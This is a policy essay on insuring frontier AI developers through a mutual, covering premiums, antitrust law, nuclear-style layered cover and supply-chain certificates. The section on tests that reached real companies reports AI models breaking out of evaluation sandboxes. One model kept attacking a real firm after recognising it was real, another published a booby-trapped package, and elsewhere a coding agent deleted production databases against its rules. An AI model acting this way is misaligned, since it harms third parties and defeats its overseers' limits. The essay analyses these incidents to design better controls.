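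The free-riding objection is that each company would like the other four to pay for the safeguard. Monitoring has the same problem, since a company that pays to investigate a dangerous developer shares the benefit with its competitors. Friedman expects companies to make safety agreements or form mutuals to protect themselves. Liability alone gives them a reason to cooperate but no way to collect the money. A mutual would help because its members could vote for the safeguard and it could then bill them all.

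Another objection is that a careful company shouldn't pay for a careless competitor. Friedman doesn't discuss fairness at length, but parts of his plan respond to this objection. Safer companies would owe smaller shares, and the company that caused the harm might have to repay its rivals over time or lose access to government grants and safe harbours. His best answer is that when a developer can't pay today, the victims bear the loss, and they have even less influence over the developer than its competitors do.

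His formula for riskiness is less convincing. He suggests using training compute, model size and revenue from AI products, which measure how large a company is but not how careful it is. A developer that bought the safeguard would owe as much as before. A bankrupt company's promise to repay is also worth little. The company's rivals would do better to use certified safeguards in the formula, so that taking care reduced their shares.

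Friedman recognises that sharing costs could make a developer less careful. His simplest remedy is to make the developer spend everything it has before anyone else pays. But he is willing to relax this rule if, for example, the developer were close to an important safety breakthrough and its collapse would do harm. That exception would be dangerous, because failing developers would claim to be close to a breakthrough in order to qualify.

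The plan also needs courts to hold developers liable. If the law gave developers a broad safe harbour for customers' misuse, rival developers might have no liability to share after a customer used one of their models to attack a power network.

### When members prefer low standards

Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might prefer modest standards. Courts often judge a company's care by its industry's usual practices, so a member that only meets the insurer's standards is less likely to be found negligent.

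Trout expects a mutual of AI developers to bring its worst members up to the usual level of safety but to have less interest in raising that level. Suppose one member invents a filter that blocks most requests for help with attacks on power networks. If it shares the filter, courts may soon expect every developer to use it, and members that adopt it late could lose cases they would have won before. Because the mutual insures those members too, it might prefer that the inventor not share the filter.

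He adds that this depends on circumstances. An insurer might still want higher standards if the risk were very large or unpredictable. The clearest remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The mutual would then save money on every accident it prevented, and a lower standard would not help it in court. Without such a law, independent directors and public reports on the mutual's standards would matter more.

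### Antitrust law and trade secrets

Competition law could make developers reluctant to form a mutual. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices, limit what they sell or keep competitors out of the market. An agreement among members not to release models before June might prevent an accident, but it would also limit what customers can buy.

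Lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading developers might be treated as a restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that the American government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks the companies don't need one.

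Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would plausibly be legal under the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would still put an explicit exemption in the law to remove doubt. This seems wise, because a company might otherwise wait years for a court to decide whether it had broken the law.

Being an insurer would only partly protect a mutual from antitrust law. A 1945 federal law exempts the business of insurance from much of antitrust law where states regulate it, but it does not exempt boycotts or coercion. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against insurers accused of using a boycott to change what liability policies covered. The exemption might protect sharing claims data to set premiums, but it would be less likely to protect an agreement to slow down training or a plan to deny insurance to a new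 competitor.

The mutual can lower this risk by making separate decisions about each member. For example, it could refuse to insure one developer's model that failed a published test. That is much easier to defend than an agreement among five companies on when to release their next models. Any exemption should clearly cover decisions about individual members, require the mutual to report them to a regulator, and exclude agreements on prices, wages and customers.

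Independent staff would also protect trade secrets. The mutual's inspectors could see a member's unreleased models, training methods and incident logs, but they would send the board only a finding and the action required. They should keep each company's data on separate systems and, like a certifier's assessors, wait before taking a job with a developer. Members' employees could help write standards and review incidents once the staff had removed confidential details.

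Averages can still reveal secrets when there are so few members. Suppose only two developers run a certain kind of agent, and the mutual reports that they had an average of six serious incidents. The one that had four can work out that its competitor had eight. The staff would have to send some averages only to the regulator. A surcharge could also reveal that a competitor's next model had a fault, so the mutual might need to delay telling other members about the surcharge until the fault was repaired or the model was released.

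## Setting premiums, limits and calls on members

A mutual has to set an ordinary premium before it can add a surcharge. Five developers forming one in late 2026 would find few prices to copy, because most insurers either don't charge separately for AI risks or are trying to avoid covering them.

### The insurance market in late 2026

According to the Hindustan Times, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, a company whose AI agent leaks customer records might claim on its cyber policy, even though the insurer didn't consider the agent when it set the premium.

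Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't put it into every policy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that state regulators reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to use other insurers.

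Specialist policies replace little of this cover. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, and some insurers cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion settlement.

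Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The National Law Review quotes a warning that the whole industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and a statement that the company may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all.

The warning about capacity in Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies selling shares list every danger they can think of, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows how thoroughly Anthropic did so. The warning also doesn't estimate how much cover the industry could provide. But Trout's expectation that the market would fail much above $500 million came from talking to insurers, who don't have this motive for listing risks.

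### Five developers in one pool

Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. The mutual's expected claims are then $200 million a year per developer, or $1 billion in total, so it could charge each member $200 million a year.

If one member installs a safeguard that halves its risk, expected claims fall by $100 million a year and everyone's premium falls to $180 million. The member with the safeguard saves $20 million, the same as each of the other four, so it won't buy the safeguard if it costs $22 million a year.

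The developer might have bought the safeguard if it were uninsured. If it has $5 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so halving the risk cuts its own expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. Once it joins the pool, the safeguard saves it $20 million instead of $25 million. This weaker incentive to reduce risk is moral hazard.

Full risk-rating solves this problem by charging each member for its own expected claims. The careful member's premium falls from $200 million to $100 million, so that member keeps the whole benefit of the safeguard.

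The mutual can use a deductible if it can't rate members individually. If each member pays the first $2 billion of any loss it causes, the safeguard saves the member $10 million in expected deductibles. It also cuts the pool's expected claims by $90 million, and the member's one-fifth share of that saving is $18 million, which brings its total saving to $28 million.

| Arrangement | Member's average yearly cost without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
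|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $5 billion in assets | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Equal premiums | $200 million | $180 million | $20 million |
| Equal premiums and a $2 billion deductible | $200 million | $172 million | $28 million |
| Full risk-rating | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A deductible of $1.25 billion would give the member the same incentive as having no insurance. Even a deductible of $5 billion, which would take everything the member owns, would raise its saving from a safeguard only to $40 million. A safeguard that costs $60 million would still benefit society by more than it costs, but a member would pay for it only if premiums were risk-rated.

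The table also shows why developers might not join voluntarily. An uninsured developer pays an average of $50 million a year, while an insured one pays $200 million. The extra $150 million covers harm that victims would otherwise have borne.

The example assumes that accidents are independent, that each member has at most one a year and that every accident costs exactly $20 billion. It also assumes that the mutual has no running costs and can always pay, and that members care only about their average costs. Adding $100 million a year for staff and inspections would raise each of the five equal premiums by $20 million. If one cause could lead to accidents at all five members together, expected claims would stay at $1 billion a year, but the mutual might owe $100 billion at once.

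Full risk-rating also assumes that the mutual knows the safeguard has halved the risk. A mutual that only partly trusted its ratings could base half of each premium on the member's own risk and divide the rest equally among all members. The member with the safeguard would then save $60 million.

### Pricing an accident that hasn't happened

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but no frontier developer has caused a $20 billion accident. Even if one had, the models would probably have changed too much since then for that claim to predict future claims well.

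The mutual could start with a scenario model, which breaks an accident into steps. Suppose ten capable groups a year try to use a developer's model to attack a power network, 2 percent get past the filters, and 5 percent of those cause a $20 billion blackout. The yearly chance of the blackout is 10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 percent, so the fair premium is $200 million. A filter that stops half of the groups now getting through would halve the premium. But errors in the estimates multiply. If the number of groups and both percentages should be twice as high, the premium is only an eighth of what it should be.

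Tests can provide one of these numbers. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores as a substitute for claims data, and Trout points out that testing an AI system to its limits is much cheaper than doing so with a nuclear plant. But it is easier to show by testing that a filter is bad than to work out the right premium for a good one. In the earlier audit, testers failed in all 300 attempts, which showed only that the success rate was probably below 1 percent. In this scenario, the premium would be $100 million at a rate of 1 percent but $1 million at 0.01 percent. The mutual could base the premium on the highest success rate that the tests haven't ruled out. A developer could then cut its premium to about $10 million by paying for 3,000 attempts, if all of them failed, so it would have a good reason to pay for more testing.

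The mutual would need expert estimates of how many groups will try, and experts may disagree widely about the overall risk. Suppose three of them put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The middle estimate gives a premium of $200 million, while the average, about 2 percent, gives about $407 million. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mutual should use the average, because it will have to pay the higher expected claims if the most worried expert is right.

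The mutual can also measure how widely customers use a model. A developer that doubles the number of agents it runs for customers may roughly double some of its risks, so its premium could rise each month with use. But a premium based on customers' use would not reflect dangers inside the company. For example, no customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

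Commercial insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Trout reports that a typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of its limit, while the few insurers that might cover an AI catastrophe would want about 6 to 10 percent. At 6 percent, $20 billion of cover would cost each developer $1.2 billion a year, six times the fair premium in the example. A mutual could also charge a high premium at first, but its members would get the money back if the risk proved smaller.

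### How insurers priced four other catastrophes

Trout examined insurers' record with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He relied mainly on loss ratios, which are claims as a share of premiums. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40 to 60 percent.

Cyber insurers have done reasonably well by this measure. Two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost them about $60 million and $3 billion, but the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. But most cyber policies exclude catastrophes or have low limits, so these profits are poor evidence that insurers could price a catastrophe.

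During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics and held capital for them. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging case. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation, while the latest government estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The premiums probably included a margin for uncertainty and profit, though, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than unusually well informed.

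Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew this cover or raised its price. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger well once they have recognised it, even if they can't measure it precisely, and badly when they haven't thought of it. He therefore suggests requiring them to search regularly for new threats. An AI mutual would have some advantage at the start, since researchers have already described attacks with biological weapons and models that escape human control. But insurers also knew about pandemics, and many still failed to foresee how one would affect their other policies.

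Profits are also a poor test of whether an insurer has priced a rare disaster correctly. If a mutual charged the five developers a tenth of the fair premium, it would still have about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), and its accounts would look excellent throughout that time.

### The objection from cyber insurance

A mutual can set the right total to collect from its members more easily than it can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurers never learned to make this distinction among their policyholders and that AI insurers won't either.

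In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Instead, insurers sent long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so companies got little reward for better security.

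*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and clients pressed for quick assessments, and that an insurer that asked for more risked losing business to a rival. Insurers also had little evidence about which defences prevented attacks. They failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, then doubled or tripled many premiums. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't fully explain it, so Trout's account of the losses may be too generous to the industry.

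Pricing by revenue would give the five developers the same weak incentives as equal premiums. In a mutual, the careful member would save its $20 million share of the $100 million, but with a stock insurer it might save nothing, because the insurer could keep the whole amount as profit.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than computer networks. Companies can hide many incidents, and the victim of a cyberattack may never know that an AI model helped write the malicious software. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data. For most other risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to act.

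Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some defences that every client must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* similarly credits nervous insurers with making extra login checks standard. Neither source shows that insured companies suffered fewer successful attacks as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers require some of these defences but say insurers have struggled to ensure that clients maintain them.

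Trout also argues that an insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover without calculating exactly how much it reduces the risk. This works when the insurer has good reason to believe the safeguard is effective. Login checks have a long track record, but few protections against an AI catastrophe do.

A mutual of five developers could avoid some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. With $20 billion at stake on each member, it could afford to keep engineers inside every company, and if membership were compulsory, it wouldn't lose members to an insurer with a shorter questionnaire. Its engineers would still have to work out which safeguards work. If they got it wrong, all five developers might spend heavily on the same useless precaution to get the discount. The incident reports that Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require would help the mutual find such mistakes.

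### What insurance did to polluters

Some insurers have managed to reward precautions. Many American states run funds that pay to clean up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks. When Michigan ended its fund, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which gave them a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that this change cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20 percent, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years, with a benefit of more than $400 million.

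The study compares private insurance with a state fund, not with having no insurance. It is therefore good evidence for risk-rating over equal premiums, but it doesn't show that buying insurance makes a company more careful.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue for insurance over other policies in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* Small tank owners can have too few assets to pay fines, so fines don't deter them enough. Owners may also ignore rules on managing the risk. An insured owner pays for its risk in advance, through its premium.

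Other studies are less favourable. Trout cites research by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which environmental liability insurance appeared to worsen companies' pollution, and a study of Chinese pollution insurance by Shi and colleagues (2023) that found at best a weak improvement.

Insurers can easily check the age and type of a storage tank, while a factory's emissions depend on what its staff do every day. That difference may explain these results better than Trout's distinction between catastrophic and minor pollution. He counts tank leaks as catastrophes, but an average leak in Michigan cost only $125,000 to clean up, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, and the state had thousands of them.

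An AI developer is more like the factory, because its staff can switch off a filter in minutes. A discount for the filter should therefore depend on continuous monitoring rather than on an inspection when the policy begins.

### Three layers of nuclear insurance

Even perfectly priced premiums would not give a new mutual enough money to cover an early accident. With the $2 billion deductible, the five members together pay $900 million a year, while one accident costs the mutual $18 billion. The mutual would need 20 years of premiums to cover that, and the chance of going 20 years without an accident is 37 percent.

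American nuclear operators face a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires them to carry liability insurance, and Congress later made the whole industry share the cost of a large accident. The law now provides for three layers:

1. Private insurers cover the first $500 million of claims for each plant site.
2. If claims exceed that amount, every operator pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this would raise about $15 billion. Operators may owe another 5 percent if claims and legal costs exceed the total.
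3. The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of these two layers. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if victims need more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted the second layer's payments for inflation in 2023, and the private cover rose to $500 million in 2024. Congress hasn't set aside money for the third layer, so victims would depend on a political decision after an accident.

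The United States has never had to use the second layer. The Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which private insurers paid. The arrangement's long survival therefore doesn't show that operators could or would pay $15 billion after a worse accident.

Five AI developers would find it much harder to copy the second layer. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion, whereas a nuclear operator pays $158 million for each reactor.

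### Finding $20 billion

Suppose the developers' mutual goes five years without an accident, which has a 78 percent chance of happening. It spends $190 million a year on reinsurance and catastrophe bonds and saves the rest of its premiums. It can also call on each member for up to $1 billion. If one member then causes a $20 billion loss, the money might come from these sources:

| Source | Amount | What could go wrong |
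|---|---|---|
| The responsible member's deductible | $2 billion | The member may be bankrupt |
| The mutual's savings | $3.5 billion | An earlier accident would have found less money |
| Reinsurance | $0.5 billion | Reinsurers may refuse to renew after a loss |
| Catastrophe bonds | $1.5 billion | The accident may not meet the bonds' conditions |
| Calls on the other four members | $4 billion | They may be short of money too |
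| Government, or nobody | $8.5 billion | Victims may receive nothing |

A reinsurer insures other insurers. In return for part of the premiums, it would agree to pay the mutual's claims within a set range, such as the first $500 million beyond what the mutual's savings can cover. Reinsurers can normally balance an earthquake in Japan against a quiet year in Florida, but they can't count on AI accidents to happen independently in the same way. They may also be exposed to AI losses through the ordinary insurers they cover, under policies that don't mention AI.

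Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how a developer would set up a separate legal entity that sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays investors a regular sum, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money pays for damage; otherwise investors get it back when the bond ends. A mutual could issue bonds in the same way.

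The main advantage of a catastrophe bond is that it raises the money before an accident, but it is hard to define the catastrophe that triggers payment. If the bond pays only when a court finds a developer liable, victims may wait years. A bond that pays whenever a cyberattack causes $10 billion of damage could pay sooner, but somebody would have to establish that AI was involved.

Investors like bonds that cover earthquakes partly because an earthquake rarely brings down the whole stock market. An AI catastrophe might, because so much of the market depends on AI companies, so investors would probably demand a higher return on bonds that cover one. A bond can raise money for the mutual, but the mutual would still have to inspect developers itself, because investors have no engineers inside those companies.

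Calls cost members nothing until the mutual needs the money, and they give members a reason to watch one another. But a $1 billion call would take a fifth of the assets of a developer with $5 billion, perhaps just when the accident had frightened its customers and lenders. Letting the developer pay in instalments would help it but make victims wait. The mutual could require each member to arrange a bank guarantee in advance, and its contract should require members who leave to keep paying calls for accidents that happened before they left.

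The mutual should promise only what it can pay. Its policy limit should be about $6.7 billion above the deductible in the first year and about $9.5 billion, not $18 billion, after five years. Claims under a $9.5 billion limit would average $95 million per member each year, so a premium of $180 million would leave a surplus that the mutual could use to raise the limit. The policy should also state the most the mutual will pay in a year, because most of the money would be gone after one accident.

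### The price of a government backstop

A government backstop is a promise to pay some or all of the losses above a certain amount. Some people in the industry have asked the American government for one, according to the Hindustan Times. The government provided something similar for terrorism losses after 2001, when the lack of insurance held up construction and air travel.

A free government backstop would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If the government paid the last $8.5 billion of each loss in the example, the safeguard would save the developer $57.5 million a year instead of $100 million, even with full risk-rating. Taxpayers would get the rest of the benefit.

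The government could restore the incentive by charging each developer a fee. A fair fee would be $85 million a year without the safeguard and $42.5 million with it. To set the fee, officials would need to know as much about each developer as the mutual does. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help, but thinks they need considerable work first. The government could instead recover the money from all developers after an accident, though that would work badly if the accident had ruined the industry.

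A government backstop would also have to define in advance which events it covers. Cyber insurers have asked for a backstop at various times, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that it is still unclear which attacks the government would treat as catastrophic or what it would want from insurers in return.

### Losses that money can't repair

Victims of some harms would get little or no compensation from any of these layers because they couldn't bring a successful claim. If AI puts millions of people out of work, they probably couldn't sue a developer for their lost wages. If criminals use a model to design an attack and leave no trace of having used it, the victims won't know whom to sue.

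Other losses are too large for a mutual to cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, which is somewhat less than American agencies often use when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion, or 500 times the loss in the example. The developer and the mutual would both go bankrupt long before they had paid that much.

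The article proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. A developer that caused a small accident could have to pay more if the same carelessness might have killed a million people. This would make the developer pay for part of the larger risk while it still has money. But this only works if a small accident happens first. Some American states also don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so in those states the mutual might have no direct stake in preventing them.

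If an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate and no court to order payment. A mutual with a $20 billion policy limit also has hardly any more reason to prevent such an event than to prevent a $20 billion accident. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.01 percent to 0.005 percent. It would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year but save the mutual only $1 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million, a premium discount based on the mutual's savings would not cover it, and the government would have to require it by law.

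## Dependence on suppliers and downstream firms

A law that requires a safeguard must also specify which company has to install it. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but another company may connect the model to bank accounts, and the bank decides how much money the model can move without a person's approval.

### One agent and six companies

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. It bought the agent from an application builder, a company that turns a general-purpose model into a product by adding instructions, tools and often further training. The builder pays a frontier developer for access to the model. The developer rents chips from a cloud provider, which bought them from a chip maker. The developer also hires an evaluation contractor to test the model for dangerous abilities.

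| Company | What it knows | What it controls | What its certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Flaws in its hardware | Chip design and security features | Whether the security features work |
| Cloud provider | How many chips the developer rents, and when | Data centres and networks | Physical security, access and reliability |
| Model developer | Training, test results and known faults | The model, its filters, updates and retirement | How a named version behaves with stated filters |
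| Application builder | The agent's instructions, tools and extra training | The agent's design and default permissions | The agent as the builder submitted it |
| Evaluation contractor | How it set up and ran the tests | The test environment | Whether the environment is sealed and monitored |
| Deployer (the bank) | Customers, accounts and complaints | Payment limits and human approval | How the bank supervises the agent |

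Now suppose the developer makes the model more agreeable, and the agent starts refunding anyone who complains forcefully. The chip maker and cloud provider notice nothing, because the chips do about as much work as before. The developer knows about the update but not that this agent can issue refunds. The contractor tested the previous version, and only for dangerous abilities. The builder hasn't changed its own code, so it sees no reason to repeat its tests. The bank sees refunds rise but can't tell whether the cause is the model, the builder's instructions or a bad month.

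Developers do release updates like this. Trout and colleagues report that OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering in 2025, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. They also warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing, so the bank might pay improper refunds for weeks.

All six certificates could be accurate the whole time, because nobody had certified the updated model inside this agent at this bank.

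### Why certificates don't add up

The more certificates a safety claim depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a claim depends on six certificates, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 74 percent (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Even if all six are right, they can miss a danger that appears only when the parts are combined.

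The builder might fine-tune the model on 5,000 of the bank's past conversations. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless, so the developer's test results may no longer apply.

New tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous while the developer's certificate remains accurate. Suppose a bank's email assistant runs on a model certified to obey an instruction hidden in an email once in every 1,000 attempts. If the assistant can only draft replies, a successful attack produces an odd draft that an employee can delete. If the firm that built the assistant lets it send money and attackers try 20,000 times a year, the bank can expect 20 unauthorised payments a year.

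In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that no attacker was involved. The agent broke its safety rules and used an access key with too many permissions. A model certificate might have stated how often the model ignores such rules, but the key's permissions determined how much damage the agent could do.

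The bank could also use the agent outside its tested scope, for example to give mortgage advice when the certifier had tested only refunds. The bank therefore needs a certificate for the assembled agent as it uses it. The certifier doesn't have to repeat all the work done upstream, but it needs four things from the other companies:

- **Version notices.** The developer should warn the builder before it changes or retires a model or alters a filter, and the builder should warn the bank. An urgent security repair can't wait, so in that case the notice could come afterwards and the certifier could quickly repeat the most important tests.
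- **Test results.** The certifier needs to know which version, filters and tools the developer tested, and what failed. It can then reuse the results that match the bank's agent and test the rest itself.
- **Limits on use.** The developer and builder should list the languages, tasks and tools that they haven't tested.
- **Incident reports.** These should travel in both directions. If 40 banks each see two strange refunds in a week, each may dismiss them as chance, but the developer would see 80 incidents involving the same version.

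Contracts have to require this exchange, because companies often keep such information to themselves. Trout and colleagues write that developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own systems' failures but little information about anyone else's. The EU's AI Act requires some reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would record details such as the system's underlying model and the cause of the failure.

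The bank's insurance may depend on the same information. A policy that covers only a named model might stop covering the agent when the developer replaces that model, even if the bank doesn't know. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by upstream model failures, at least for now, but point out that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without good logs. The builder should therefore record the model version, instructions and tools the agent used for each payment. Otherwise, the bank and its insurer could argue for years about whether the model or the builder's software was at fault.

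### Tests that reached real companies

Poor communication between a developer and its contractor caused damage in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, all of which involved test environments at the contractor Irregular.

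Each model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access. Because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, the models did have access, without either company knowing.

- Irregular had given one fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
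- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. During the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the firm's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

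Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the break-in. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

Both companies were partly responsible for the set-up. Irregular ran the environment and chose the unlucky name. Anthropic wrote the misleading instructions and, as is standard in such tests, supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic says that either company could have read the records more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped. It is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is Anthropic's own account, but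 the company has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with access to test transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

A certificate for Irregular would have prevented little if it had covered only the quality of its tests or the security of its office computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Its list is a good first draft of what a supplier certificate should cover:

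1. Before each evaluation, the contractor confirms that the environment can connect only to the model.
2. The contractor asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and repairs any weakness it finds.
3. It checks that the task is solvable. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, the model started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target.
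4. It gives the model limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still makes sense if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
5. It monitors the test live and stops the model if it goes outside those limits.

Someone independent would still have to check that the contractor does these things. An assessor could arrive unannounced, try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and compare the result with the instructions given to the model. Checking only the network or only the instructions might not have revealed the problem.

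Sealing the network won't work for every test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For tests like that, the certificate should focus on the limits given to the model and on live monitoring.

### One flaw and thousands of claims

A contractor that works for several developers could make the same mistake with all of their models. Shared dependencies like this create accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Three cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents rely on.

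RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulated losses across different kinds of insurance. One of its two authors, Sasha Romanosky, also worked on the AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues, which has its own list of six sources of accumulation risk:

| Source | How it could cause many losses at once |
|---|---|
| Changes in the law | A court ruling makes thousands of companies liable for their agents' mistakes |
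| Cloud providers | An outage stops agents at many companies |
| Applications and tools | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, since discovered, could have leaked customer data from every agent built with it |
| Model developers | An update spreads a fault to every product that uses the model |
| Weaknesses common to many models | The same trick gets past the safeguards of every developer's models |
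| Interactions between agents | Agents react to one another's mistakes and make them worse, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash |

Some features of the industry reduce these risks. Trout and colleagues note that most application builders keep a backup model from another developer, and that developers repair flaws quickly. A backup works well in an outage, because the builder can see that the main model has stopped. It is much less useful when the main model keeps running but gives bad answers, since the builder may not know to switch. The bank's certificate would also have to cover the agent running on the backup model. Otherwise, the bank would be using an uncertified combination of agent and model during an outage.

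Insurers have trouble measuring how much of this risk they carry. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says current tests of AI models don't measure whether failures would hit several insured companies together, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Claims records may not reveal it either. A report by the insurer Allianz, described in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), warns that companies may record AI losses as cyber, crime or product-liability losses. Allianz also counts losses that AI worsens but doesn't cause. For example, if the bank had replaced its call centre with the agent, an ordinary cloud outage could leave nobody to answer customers.

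aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He is much more worried about a faulty model that leads to thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 companies each claimed $1 million, the total would be $10 billion, 20 times the $500 million loss. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

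### Why five developers can't absorb a shared flaw

A mutual of five frontier developers could not rely on its other members after such an event. In the earlier example, each member has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. If accidents are independent, the chance that all five have one in the same year is one in ten billion (0.01⁵).

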